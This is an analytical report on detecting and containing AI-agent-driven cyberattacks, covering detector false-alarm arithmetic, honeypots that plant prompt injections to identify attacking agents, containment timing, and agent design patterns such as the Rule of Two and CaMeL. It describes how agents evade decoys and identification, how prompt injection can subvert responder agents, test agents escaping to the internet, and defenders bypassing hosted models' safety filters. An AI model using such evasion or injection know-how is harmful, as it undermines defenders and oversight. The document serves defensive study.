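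Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that adding BewAIre's second stage raised accuracy on 690 test changes from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false alarms from 17 to zero. That accuracy leaves one error, which must have been a missed malicious change because there were no false alarms.

The investigating agent never receives a change that the first model has cleared, so Datadog made the first model flag changes more readily. Datadog also added a conventional program to check for web addresses that imitate its own, because the first model had classified some of them as genuine.

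Datadog now also uses BewAIre on whole software packages, and it detected 95.5% of the packages in a collection of confirmed malicious ones. It checks two public registries for updates every ten minutes. In May it flagged a malicious version of the node-ipc package within five minutes, and Datadog told its customers less than 50 minutes later. These figures come from Datadog, which also offers the system to customers.

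### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 pull requests in a week are malicious. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990 raises about 100 false alarms. Even if it also catches all 10 malicious requests, only about one alarm in 11 is real. Reviewing those 110 alarms at 15 minutes each would take more than 27 hours a week.

With m malicious and b harmless requests, a detection rate D and a false-alarm rate F, the share of alarms that are real is

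m × D / (m × D + b × F)

The table assumes that the detector catches every malicious request, which is the best case.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per week | Real alarms, if 10 requests are malicious | Real alarms, if 1 is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | About 100 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.03% | About 3 | 77% | 25% |

The first and last rows correspond to BewAIre's history. Early prototypes wrongly flagged more than 10% of changes, and Datadog spent six months bringing the rate below 0.03%. Its engineers listed known false alarms in the model's instructions, excluded patterns they knew to be safe, and added hundreds of labelled examples. They also ran BewAIre on real pull requests for several months and judged each alert by hand.

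The later test produced no false alarms, but it included fewer than 690 harmless changes, so the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be 0.4%, or about 40 a week. The months of use on real pull requests are better evidence that the rate is low.

Automation makes attacks easier to tell from ordinary activity in one respect, because it raises the number of malicious requests. If a program opens 100 malicious pull requests instead of 10, the same 100 false alarms come with up to 100 real alarms. Catching one malicious pull request may also be enough for the defender to find the rest.

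But once an attacker finds a version that the detector misses, the detector will probably miss copies of it too. Automation therefore helps the defender most while the attacker is still searching for that version. An attacker who can run the same detector privately, as anyone can with a published one, may finish the search before sending anything to the target.

People also have to act on alarms. In June, an alert showed OpenAI's agents scanning the internal network, and the company's on-call staff did not respond firmly enough.

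### What behaviour and pace can add

An attacker can reword an injection without changing what it makes the agent do, so a guard called DeAction tries to catch attacks by checking whether each action fits the user's task. In the pop-up experiment, it blocked many clicks on requests to enable notifications or install a browser extension because they were unrelated to the task. The original attack's success rate fell from 89% to 70% against the first agent and from 92% to 61% against the second.

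Adaptation raised those rates to 74% and 88%. DeAction also interrupted the first agent in 43 of 60 runs on pages that were clean or had only a cookie banner, compared with 5 of 60 for the second. Ordinary tasks involve many small actions that the user never mentioned, and a guard can't easily tell these from actions induced by an attacker.

Defenders usually monitor accounts by comparing current activity with past activity, which works poorly for agents because their work varies so much. Elastic, which sells security software, recommends watching instead for harmful outcomes, such as a program that processes datasets opening a command shell, searching for passwords or contacting an unfamiliar server. It advises keeping alerts for these outcomes on even when an approved agent is responsible.

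Defenders can follow that advice without knowing whether a person or a machine is behind the activity. Elastic matched its rules to public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion and replayed the attack with mock data, so it has not shown that the rules would have caught the real attack in time.

Pace can reveal an attack even when each action looks normal. Unit 42 recommends looking for bursts of requests, several logins at the same time, and rapid switches from refused to accepted requests. A run of refusals followed by a success may mean a program has tried stolen credentials from a list until one worked. Unit 42 also suggests watching for accounts that suddenly start using language models.

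These patterns are a much clearer sign of an attack in an employee's account than in an agent's, because a company's own agents may log in to several services at once, retry failed requests and send hundreds of queries in a minute. Unit 42 warns that attackers who use the victim's AI services, as in the ten-hour intrusion, can also hide their agents' traffic among the company's normal AI traffic.

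Some automated attacks aren't especially fast. The agents that broke into Hugging Face together averaged fewer than three recorded actions a minute, which wouldn't trigger a simple speed limit. A defender would have had to combine weak signals to notice that actions from many places served one purpose, as Hugging Face's AI-assisted triage eventually did.

### Decoys for AI agents

A decoy server, or honeypot, largely avoids the base-rate problem because legitimate users have no reason to connect to it. In late 2024, Reworr and Volkov described in *LLM Agent Honeypot* the honeypots they had built for the non-profit Palisade Research to catch AI agents. They made the servers look vulnerable, gave some of them names that suggested government systems, and spread them over ten internet addresses in several countries.

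The researchers used two tests to separate agents from other visitors. First, they planted prompt injections in the server's messages and files. A fixed script ignores such text, while an agent might follow it or answer a question in it. A person could also answer, so the second test measured how quickly the visitor replied. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

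Response speed distinguished machines from people, but most ordinary scripts also responded in under 1.7 seconds, so the planted text was needed to tell agents from scripts.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight potential agents. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a public dashboard with data up to December 2025, shows 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three that passed both tests. This is about one potential agent per 1.2 million interactions.

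The true number of agents was probably higher. The test counts only agents that respond to an injection, which developers train models to resist. The servers also offered only one kind of remote login, while the attacking agents in the 2026 incidents targeted code repositories, cloud services and web applications. There is no published data after 2025, so the count is weak evidence of how common attacking agents are now.

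*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested planted instructions on five recent models. The researchers planted an instruction in a decoy server for the attacking agent to report which model it was. In 30 runs, no agent gave its real name. The agents sent 27 replies, mostly empty or with made-up names, so defenders could still tell that something had read and understood the instruction. But the instruction also exposed the decoy. In 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could judge fairly, the agent told its operator that the server was a trap.

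Pasquini and colleagues had more success with decoys that contained no injection. The decoys imitated real services and required an agent to provide identifying details before it could get what it wanted. To obtain fake deployment keys, for example, an agent had to name its model and write a short record of a planned change. The researchers then compared the writing with samples from known models.

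Combining the stated name with the writing style identified the right model among 15 candidates about 90% of the time. Most of that accuracy came from the stated name, since writing style alone identified the model in only about half of the runs. Another decoy identified the harness, the software around the model, from four candidates in 92% of runs. It used details such as how long the harness waited for a reply before giving up.

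Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier method, Trace, that identified the model family in 98% of sessions from the commands typed on a decoy. That test was easier because Trace chose among seven models in a single scenario.

All these methods identify which agent is present, but not whether it is malicious. The defender infers that from its attack on the decoy. On a real service, legitimate customers may use the same model and harness as an attacker. The results are more useful for linking attacks from different accounts, though two attackers may use the same popular software.

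Decoys also work only if attackers fail to recognise them. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study in which an attacking agent identified 97% of freely available honeypots when its instructions listed the signs to look for, and 19% without the list. Attackers can easily share such a list with each other.

Tracebit has tried using decoys to stop attacking agents as well as detect them. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that the company added prompt injections to its decoy resources and credentials, and that the injections were very effective in its tests. Tracebit sells decoys, and the method works only if attacking agents keep obeying injections.

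### How long will the traces last?

Unit 42 lists three traces that can indicate an attack by AI agents: structured notes in Markdown, cache files left by Python programs, and paired folders of supporting files. Legitimate coding agents may leave the same traces, so finding them on a developer's computer proves little. Finding them on a database server where nobody writes software would be more suspicious.

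An attacker can easily avoid leaving such files, for example by telling the agent to delete them or keep its notes elsewhere. Defenders will probably find them only until attackers start doing this. The attacker in Unit 42's case left one trace on purpose, an 80-page report by the agent on the victim's security weaknesses.

Other traces come from the agents' mistakes. In the Hugging Face intrusion, those Elastic lists include repeating actions that had already succeeded, following a skilled step with a malformed command, and leaving encryption keys behind. Elastic recommends using these signs to help interpret other alerts, not as sufficient grounds for blocking activity. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, though agents working in parallel may keep duplicating one another's work.

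Writing style may be a longer-lasting clue to which model an attacker is using. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the models gave their correct name in 8% of runs, down from 95%. They could still be identified from their writing in 77% of runs, down from 81%. But the instruction covered only the name, and an attacker could also tell the agent to change its style or have a second model rewrite everything it sends.

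Defenders will have to keep changing their decoys too. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the Palisade honeypot, predicts that the planted prompts will need routine updates and says that agents could add human-like delays to defeat the speed test. Pasquini and colleagues used AI agents to design, attack and revise their decoys, so that they can replace any that attackers learn to recognise.

Unlike deleting a few files, adding delays slows an attack. But an attacker who can afford hundreds of agents could run each one at a human pace and still finish quickly if the defender doesn't link the agents to one another.

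## How fast must a response be, and what can be automated?

Detecting an attack helps only if a person or a program then stops it. A response comes in time if

time to detect + time to decide + time to contain < attacker's time to the goal

with both sides counted from the same moment. People can win this race against attacks that take hours, provided someone is on duty. Attacks that take minutes need an automatic response, and when the harm takes seconds, only prevention works.

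### Seconds, minutes and hours

Suppose an on-call engineer needs 20 minutes: one for the alert to arrive, five to reach a computer, ten to work out what is happening and four to revoke the stolen credential. An automatic rule might need 20 seconds, mostly for detection, since Datadog's detector took 16 seconds to raise an alert after hackerbot-claw's first command ran.

| Harm | Attacker's time | Engineer (20 minutes) | Automatic rule (20 seconds) |
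|---|---|---|---|
| An agent obeys an injection and emails out a file | A few seconds | Too late | Too late |
| A thief uses a cloud key to reach and copy a database, as in the Sysdig case | 5 minutes 52 seconds | Too late | In time |
| Agents go from their first command at Hugging Face to administrator access | About 6 hours 40 minutes | In time | In time |

For the emailed file, the defender needs a control that acts before the file goes outside the company, such as a program that refuses the tool call or a token that doesn't permit sending files there. Holding outgoing mail for ten minutes would also help, because it would give the automatic rule time to work.

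In the Sysdig case, the engineer would have arrived 14 minutes after the last database query. But the attacker had entered the first server about an hour before using the cloud key. A defender who noticed that entry would have had 69 minutes, so a 20-minute response would have been fast enough. Earlier detection can therefore gain more time than faster containment. The point from which the defender measures the available time also matters. At Trivy, the attacker had probably held the token for more than a day before the 19-minute episode.

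Hugging Face's engineers in principle had hours to respond, but the company seems to have recognised the intrusion only on the Monday, about two days after the first command. Revoking a key a few seconds faster would have made no difference.

A late response still helps when harm builds up over time. At $100,000 a day, stolen AI access costs about $69 a minute, so the engineer would limit the bill to roughly $1,400. Some thieves run up charges faster. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to a victim's language models in the first two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. A spending cap set in advance would limit the loss however quickly the requests came.

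### What the industry's figures measure

Security companies publish several measures of attack speed that are easy to confuse. The table uses figures from Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2025* (2025) and *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), CrowdStrike (2026), and the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident response business.

| Company | What it times | Cases | Result for 2025 | Earlier result |
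|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Initial compromise to confirmed data theft | Its own response cases | Fastest quarter within 72 minutes, median two days | Fastest quarter within 285 minutes, median about two days (2024) |
| CrowdStrike | Initial access to movement onto another system | Criminal intrusions | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | Average about 48 minutes (2024) |
| Mandiant | Initial access to a second group having access | Intrusions handed from one group to another | Median 22 seconds | Median over eight hours (2022) |
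| Mandiant | Attacker's arrival to detection | Investigations of targeted attacks | Median 14 days | Median 11 days (2024) |

CrowdStrike reports a 65% increase in speed, which implies the 48 minutes for 2024.

The most widely quoted of these figures is Unit 42's 72 minutes, the time by which the fastest quarter of cases with confirmed data theft had reached that stage. Unit 42's report draws on more than 750 cases between October 2024 and September 2025, but compares attack speeds by calendar year. Its clients called for help after an incident escalated, so the sample leaves out attacks that companies stopped themselves, and the attacks in it are probably faster than attacks in general. Unit 42 also says its cases lean towards larger organisations with more mature security.

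The fall from 285 to 72 minutes also makes the change look larger than it was. In 2024, 19% of cases reached data theft within an hour and 25% within 285 minutes, so the share within 72 minutes was between 19% and 25%. In 2025 it was 25%. The fourfold speed-up therefore reflects at most six more cases in every hundred reaching data theft within 72 minutes. The share doing so within an hour rose from 19% to 22%, and the median time stayed at about two days.

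Some retellings, such as BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds*, omit that the 72-minute figure applies only to the fastest quarter of attacks. An even shorter time, 25 minutes, comes from an AI-assisted attack that Unit 42 simulated. SMEStreet's *Palo Alto Networks Report Flags Gaps In Cloud Incident Response* compares what appears to be the same 25 minutes, a best case, with an average of 44 days for breaches in 2021.

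Mandiant's 22-second figure measures how quickly one criminal group hands access to another, not how fast either group attacks. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to others, such as ransomware gangs. They used to sell it on underground markets, which took hours. Now they often install the second group's tools during the initial infection, so the second group has access almost at once but may not use it for days. Mandiant sensibly concludes that defenders should treat a minor malware alert as urgent and clean up before the second group starts work.

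Most companies may benefit more from detecting intrusions sooner than from containing them faster. In 2024, the median time to data theft in Unit 42's cases was about two days, while the median time to detection was seven days. The two medians may come from different sets of cases, but they suggest that the typical victim noticed the attacker days after losing the data. In Mandiant's ransomware cases for 2025, 44% of victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers. A company that learns of an intrusion this late would gain little from containing it in ten seconds instead of ten minutes.

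### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

AI probably accounts for some of it, but these figures can't show how much, because they combine intrusions that involved AI with those that did not.

The companies also disagree about AI's role. In a press release on its figures, CrowdStrike (2026) attributes the shorter times to AI. It reports that attacks by groups known to use AI rose 89% in 2025, but a rise in the number of attacks doesn't show that AI made any of them faster. In its summary, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, likewise presents the 72 minutes as a sign that AI is speeding up attacks. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and blames most successful intrusions on ordinary human and system failures.

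Unit 42's own staff are more cautious than the headline. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, published after the February report, threat intelligence director Andy Piazza argues that media coverage makes AI-enabled attacks seem more common than they are, partly because there is a market for stories about AI. Piazza had seen no meaningful shift in attackers' capabilities. His colleague Richard Emerson puts more weight on recent cases, including an extortion attack in which an AI agent managed several stages but was not fully autonomous.

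The shorter times have other plausible explanations. Attacks were speeding up before capable AI agents existed. The fastest quarter of Unit 42's cases reached data theft within 15 hours in 2021 and in under five hours in 2024. Attackers also log in with stolen credentials more often, so they don't have to break in. One criminal group, which CrowdStrike calls SNARKY SPIDER, phones employees and tricks them into giving up their accounts. It has stolen data less than five minutes after taking over an account. The account gives the group direct access to the company's online services, so it doesn't need to move to another system, and CrowdStrike's 29-minute measure doesn't apply.

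All three companies sell products or services for responding to attacks, so they benefit when customers believe that attacks are getting faster. That is a reason to be careful with the explanation, though not to dismiss the measurements. The 2025 data also predate the main public cases of attacks by AI agents. The AI-assisted intrusion that took just under ten hours was slower than the fastest quarter of the mostly ordinary intrusions in the data, although the two measurements end at different points. The agents in that case did a great deal in ten hours, and time to data theft doesn't measure that breadth.

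### What automatic containment does

Unit 42 finds that containment often stalls because nobody knows who may order it or because someone has to check each step by hand. The remedy is to decide before an attack who may order containment and which steps need a manual check. An automatic response to a stolen agent token could work as follows.

1. Before any incident, the company decides which alerts trigger which actions, who has approved them, and which systems the program must never touch. It also lists the connections it may need to cut. One victim of the Drift token theft found nearly 100 other outside applications connected to its Salesforce account, many of them unused or belonging to former employees.
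2. When a qualifying alert arrives, the program revokes the token. It must also revoke any refresh token, or the attacker can simply obtain a new one.
3. It ends open sessions. Changing a password does not necessarily log out someone who is already in, and some services accept a signed token until it expires without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. For those services, the program has to block the account at the service itself.
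4. It freezes the build pipeline, so that the attacker can't publish software or use a pipeline job to extract more credentials.
5. It isolates the affected accounts and machines from the network but keeps the machines and their logs, because investigators will need the evidence.
6. An engineer takes over, finds out what else the attacker reached, and replaces those credentials too. The engineer then checks that the old ones no longer work. Cline deleted the wrong token and Aqua Security missed some, and in both cases this kind of check could have exposed the mistake.

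Steps 2 to 5 can take seconds. Step 6 may take days, and automation helps much less with it, because a list of approved actions can't include a fix for an attacker's way back in that nobody has found.

### When should a program act without asking?

Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that immediate action would prevent, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is worthwhile on average if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

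p > C / (C + H)

Suppose ending a session costs $10 of an employee's time and could prevent $10,000 of harm. The program should then act if the alarm has more than a 0.1% chance of being real. If freezing the release pipeline costs $20,000 and could prevent $100,000 of harm, the threshold is about 17%.

If ten of 10,000 pull requests are malicious and the false-alarm rate is 1%, about 9% of alarms are real. That is more than enough to justify ending sessions, but not enough to justify freezing the pipeline. At the 0.03% false-alarm rate that Datadog reached, about 77% of alarms would be real, and the program could do both.

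H is only the harm that would occur while waiting for a person. If an attack takes seven hours to reach its goal and an engineer can respond in 20 minutes, waiting adds little harm, so it makes sense to ask the engineer first. The case for acting automatically is strongest when the attack takes minutes and the action is easy to undo.

### How automatic containment can backfire

False alarms do more harm when a program acts on them. A hundred false alarms a week waste an analyst's time, but if each one freezes the pipeline for half an hour, developers lose up to 50 hours of pipeline time. They would probably demand exceptions, which an attacker could then exploit.

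An attacker may also trigger a shutdown on purpose. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, which lets a stranger lock out its owner. A rule that freezes a pipeline after any suspicious pull request gives outsiders similar power over a public project, and software can file such requests all day. A better rule revokes only the misused credential, so an attacker who triggers it loses that credential while everyone else can keep working. A limit on how many accounts or machines the program can isolate in an hour also helps, though an attacker who knows the limit could use it up before the real attack.

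AI agents that respond to attacks are also exposed to prompt injection. Unit 42 recommends letting agents investigate complex alerts and, after validation, isolate systems and revoke credentials themselves. To do this, an agent has to read logs, which contain file names, commands and messages that the attacker wrote. The attacker could put instructions in that text to make the agent dismiss the alert or isolate the wrong machine. The agent would also break the Rule of Two, since it reads untrusted text, reaches sensitive systems and can change them.

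CrowdStrike counted more than 90 organisations in 2025 where attackers had injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools, mainly to steal credentials and cryptocurrency. The tools were not necessarily security tools, so the count doesn't measure how often anyone has manipulated an agent responding to an attack.

The company can reduce this risk by letting the agent choose only from a short list of actions and having a conventional program check each choice against fixed limits. The simple rules should also keep running independently, so an agent compromised by an injection can't cancel them.

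### Does AI make responders faster?

AI can handle more material than people can. CrowdStrike reports that its threat-hunting service raises 14 million possible detections a day but sends customers only about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 possible detections. No human team could do all that sorting. However, these numbers don't measure how many attacks the service missed or how quickly it stopped the others.

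Hugging Face's AI agents rebuilt the attack's timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that the agents saved days of work, but this is untested because nobody did the same analysis by hand. The agents did this work after the company had detected the intrusion, so they mostly sped up the investigation.

In a Palo Alto Networks survey reported by SMEStreet, 74% of organisations said they can detect and contain a cloud attack within 24 hours, which would still be too late for a ten-hour intrusion. Half of the respondents said that analysts spend 50% of their time connecting data from different sources. If AI did all of that work instantly, the engineer with the 20-minute response might understand the alert in five minutes instead of ten, reducing the total to 15 minutes. That is useful, but still far too slow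 for the last six minutes of the Sysdig case.

None of this evidence comes from a controlled trial, in which similar teams would handle the same staged attack with and without AI. Such a trial should count wrong decisions as well as measure response time, because a team can respond faster by checking less.

### When the model refuses to help

Hugging Face began its analysis with leading commercial models, through their developers' online services. It had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, along with malicious code and traces of the attacker's control servers. The developers' safety filters blocked these requests because, as Hugging Face explains, they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

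Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one, but it does not argue against safety filters on hosted models. A smaller company may lack the hardware or staff to run its own model.

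Other defenders have had the same problem. Forkast cites a February 2026 CSO Online article about security researchers and authorised testers whose AI tools refused legitimate work.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme loosens the filters for defenders whose identity OpenAI has checked. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI refused them less often on tasks such as analysing malware and writing detection rules, but still blocked requests for credential theft. It has also committed $10 million in credits to teams doing defensive security work. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the intrusion.

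SecureWorld also reports that Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, thinks no leading developer offered incident responders a verified way around the filters. Her claim seems too strong, since OpenAI's programme already covered malware analysis, which is close to what Hugging Face needed. But a company that applies only after finding an intruder adds the developer's approval time to its own response time. It would do better to apply in advance and keep a self-hosted model as a backup. Trusted accounts also need strong protection, because anyone who steals one also gets the looser filters.

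### Reporting deadlines

Legal deadlines for reporting a breach can be much longer than the attack itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach. An attacker who needed 72 minutes per theft could complete 60 in a row in that time. The 72 hours also start only when the organisation notices the breach, which may be days or weeks after the attack.

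A report filed within days can help later victims of a long campaign, though it comes too late to save the data the first victim has already lost. The Drift attacker, for example, kept copying data for at least ten days. If the first victim had noticed at once and warned the others within 72 hours, at least a week of the campaign would have remained.

Faster attacks call for faster warnings, sent directly to whoever can revoke the stolen credential. The warning only needs to identify the credential and the reason for suspicion. The full report can follow once investigators know what happened.

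## Which security models still hold against automated attackers?

When an attack finishes before anyone can respond, the damage depends on what the attacker could already reach. A security model specifies in advance what attackers can do, what the defender has to protect, and which controls protect it. Models that rely on attackers running out of time or patience do badly against automation. Removing access altogether works much better, but it can also stop agents from doing useful work.

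### Assumptions that automation breaks

Organisations rarely write down that they expect attackers to be busy, but many of their decisions depend on it.

| Assumption | A decision that depends on it | What automation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have little time | Leaving weekend alerts until Monday | Agents work through the weekend |
| They follow one lead at a time | Treating alerts from different systems as unrelated | Many agents follow different leads at once |
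| They skip low-value targets | Leaving an old test server unpatched | Trying one more target costs almost nothing |
| They give up after failures | Accepting a filter that blocks 99% of attempts | A program tries again |
| Small weaknesses stay separate | Rating each flaw as minor on its own | Agents can search for combinations |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face contradicted most of these assumptions. Hundreds of them worked in parallel through a weekend, and they kept going even though most of their actions failed. Being a small target also offers less protection, since the campaign that opened over 475 malicious pull requests succeeded mostly against hobby projects.

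It was never safe to assume that attackers would exploit small weaknesses only one at a time, because skilled people have always combined them. Software makes these combinations easier to find. In its report on the intrusion, OpenAI warns that a company may miss a path through several weaknesses if it assesses each one separately. Lorica (2026) makes a related point about obscurity in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*. Keeping an internal address unknown to outsiders gives little protection against software that tries everything it can reach.

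Other assumptions still hold when attacks are automated. Attackers must pay for computing, wait for someone to load what they have poisoned, and get access to a tool before they can misuse it.

### Controls that sometimes fail, and limits that don't depend on luck

Trained refusal, filters and human approval stop some attacks and miss others. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that a filter forces an attacker to fool two models instead of one, but can't guarantee that the attacker will fail. Human approval can also fail because tired reviewers approve unsafe actions, and an attacker who can trigger hundreds of approval requests can tire them further.

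Defenders can use automation to improve these controls. Ruan and colleagues had a language model study attacks that had got past an agent's defences and then revise the defences. Attacks succeeded 13% to 66% of the time against handmade defences. The success rates against the revised defences were 1.0% for indirect prompt injection, 6.7% for poisoned memory, 10.2% for poisoned skills and 15.4% for direct injection. Even 1.0% is too high if an attacker can make hundreds of attempts.

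A fixed limit on what an agent can do holds however many times an attacker tries. An agent without a payment tool can't make a payment. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends working out the most serious action each agent can complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. In its example, a coding agent can propose a fix but has no authority to merge it. A malicious instruction can then waste the agent's time or produce a bad proposal, but the agent can't put that proposal into production, though a careless reviewer still could.

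*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) measured how well such limits work. Each agent ran in its own compartment on seL4, a small kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls what programs can reach), and could call only the tools it had permission to use. Alhindi ran 249 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking and Slack settings three times each, using GPT-4o-mini, an old model that often follows injected instructions.

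Limiting agents to the tools their task needed reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 7%. The kernel blocked all 2,095 calls that the model under attack made to tools it hadn't been given. The attacks that still succeeded all used tools the task required. About half used the payment tool, because permission to pay a bill doesn't restrict who receives the money.

Alhindi also tested the worst case by replacing the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. With the limits in place, 67 of the 249 attacks (27%) succeeded. The 7% figure was lower partly because a fooled model doesn't always carry out an attack properly. An optimiser could therefore push the success rate from 7% towards 27%, but exceeding 27% would require wider permissions or a flaw in the system that enforces them.

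When not under attack, agents completed 58% of their tasks with the limits and 68% without them, a difference that could be chance with only 37 tasks. Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's solution to each task, so they were close to ideal. A company that has to set permissions before it knows the task would grant broader ones, so more attacks would succeed.

Fixed limits fail when the code that enforces them has a flaw, as when OpenAI's test agents reached the open internet through the package server. Automated attackers can search for such flaws, which is a good reason to keep the enforcing code small. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and machine-checked proofs show that certain versions enforce permissions correctly. Alhindi's prototype used a setup that the proofs don't cover, so it demonstrates the design but lacks their full guarantee.

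### The arithmetic of layers

Defenders often stack several imperfect controls. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

By the formula for repeated attempts, 1,000 attempts still give an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success. A fourth independent layer of the same quality would reduce this to about 10%, and a fifth to about 1%. Each new layer roughly offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. That works well against a person, but an attacker using a program can often make ten times as many attempts with less effort than a defender needs to build another layer.

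The layers may not be independent either. Suppose the second misses half of the attacks that got past the first, and the third misses half of what remains. Each might still miss only 10% when tested alone, but together they let through

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

or 25 times as much as independent layers would. If all three miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through, and an attacker who keeps trying new ones has a 99% chance of success within 44 attempts.

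Layers that use the same language model are especially likely to share weaknesses. In the browser study by Chen and colleagues, a separate check by the same model missed 26% of the injections that the model had followed, so a developer who assumed the check's errors were independent of the model's would overestimate the check's value.

OpenAI recommends overlapping, independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks, with extra protection for the controls themselves. A fixed limit is especially useful as one of these layers. If it forbids an action, the attacker's chance of getting that action past all the layers is zero, however weak the others are. Only the other layers can stop an attack that uses actions the limit allows.

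### Meta's Rule of Two

The Rule of Two, which Microsoft recommends for agents in build pipelines, comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Under this rule, an agent may have no more than two of the following in one session: untrusted input, sensitive access, and the power to change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

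Suppose an assistant reads incoming email, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message could tell it to forward private mail to an attacker. To guard against this, the developer could let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment with no private data. Or the developer could let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent's abilities can also change partway through a task. For example, it can browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens private files.

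The rule builds on the "lethal trifecta", Simon Willison's earlier warning about how agents leak private data. In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), Willison calls the rule the best practical advice available while no defence against injection is reliable. But in an addition to that piece, he objects to calling an agent safe if it reads untrusted text and can change things but has no private data. Such an agent could still vandalise a public wiki. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of injection.

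Another weakness is that developers usually apply the rule to one agent at a time. Alhindi simulated an accounts office in which one agent read suppliers' email, another checked invoices, a coordinator managed the bank's list of payees, and two more approved and made payments. Each agent followed the rule, but because they passed text to one another, a supplier's words could reach agents that saw private records and could change things.

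Alhindi then sent the office a genuine invoice with a note asking AI assistants to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in seven. The office lost no money because it had approved each invoice with the old account details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

Alhindi's method can find such problems before the agents run. It maps every route text can take between agents, then looks for any agent that can make changes and can receive both untrusted text and private data. To fix the accounts office, Alhindi replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The note then reached no agent in 40 runs. This works when a task needs only a few fixed fields, but it wouldn't help a team that has to summarise customers' letters.

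Meta gives no figures for how much useful work the rule prevents agents from doing. The loss is probably large for general assistants, since much of their value comes from reading strangers' messages and private files and acting on both.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe with current language models. They propose six designs for agents with narrower jobs, all based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

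| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Pick a different listed action, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools read one document each and return restricted answers, such as yes or no | Cause a document to be misclassified |
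| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without any tools | Corrupt the information that the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

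In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) estimate how much protection an agent gets from fixing its plan before it reads anything untrusted, with no other defense. AgentDojo's banking tests pair 16 user tasks with nine attacks, for 144 combinations. In 97 of these, about two-thirds, the attack needs an action that wouldn't appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan first generally defeats it. In the other 47, the plan may already contain everything the attacker needs.

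Garby and colleagues also found an exception. When the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program that could call any tool the file specified. This gave control of the plan back to whoever had written the file.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a planner that never sees untrusted data can't do a task when the necessary steps appear only in that data. A coding agent might face this problem whenever a bug report explains how to reproduce the bug.

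### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns with a record of where each piece of data came from. If a user asked an agent to pay the invoice in a plumber's latest email, the process would go like this, based on the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026).

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
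2. An interpreter, which is a conventional program, runs the code and makes the tool calls.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the amount and account number. It has no tools, and the privileged model doesn't see what it returns.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source, so the account number stays marked as coming from the email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy. If the policy accepts only account numbers from the user's saved payees, it blocks the payment.

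A malicious email can change a value but can't add a step to the program. However, the policy in this example would also block a payment to an honest plumber who wasn't yet a saved payee. Policies like this are the main reason CaMeL can make agents less useful.

### What CaMeL costs

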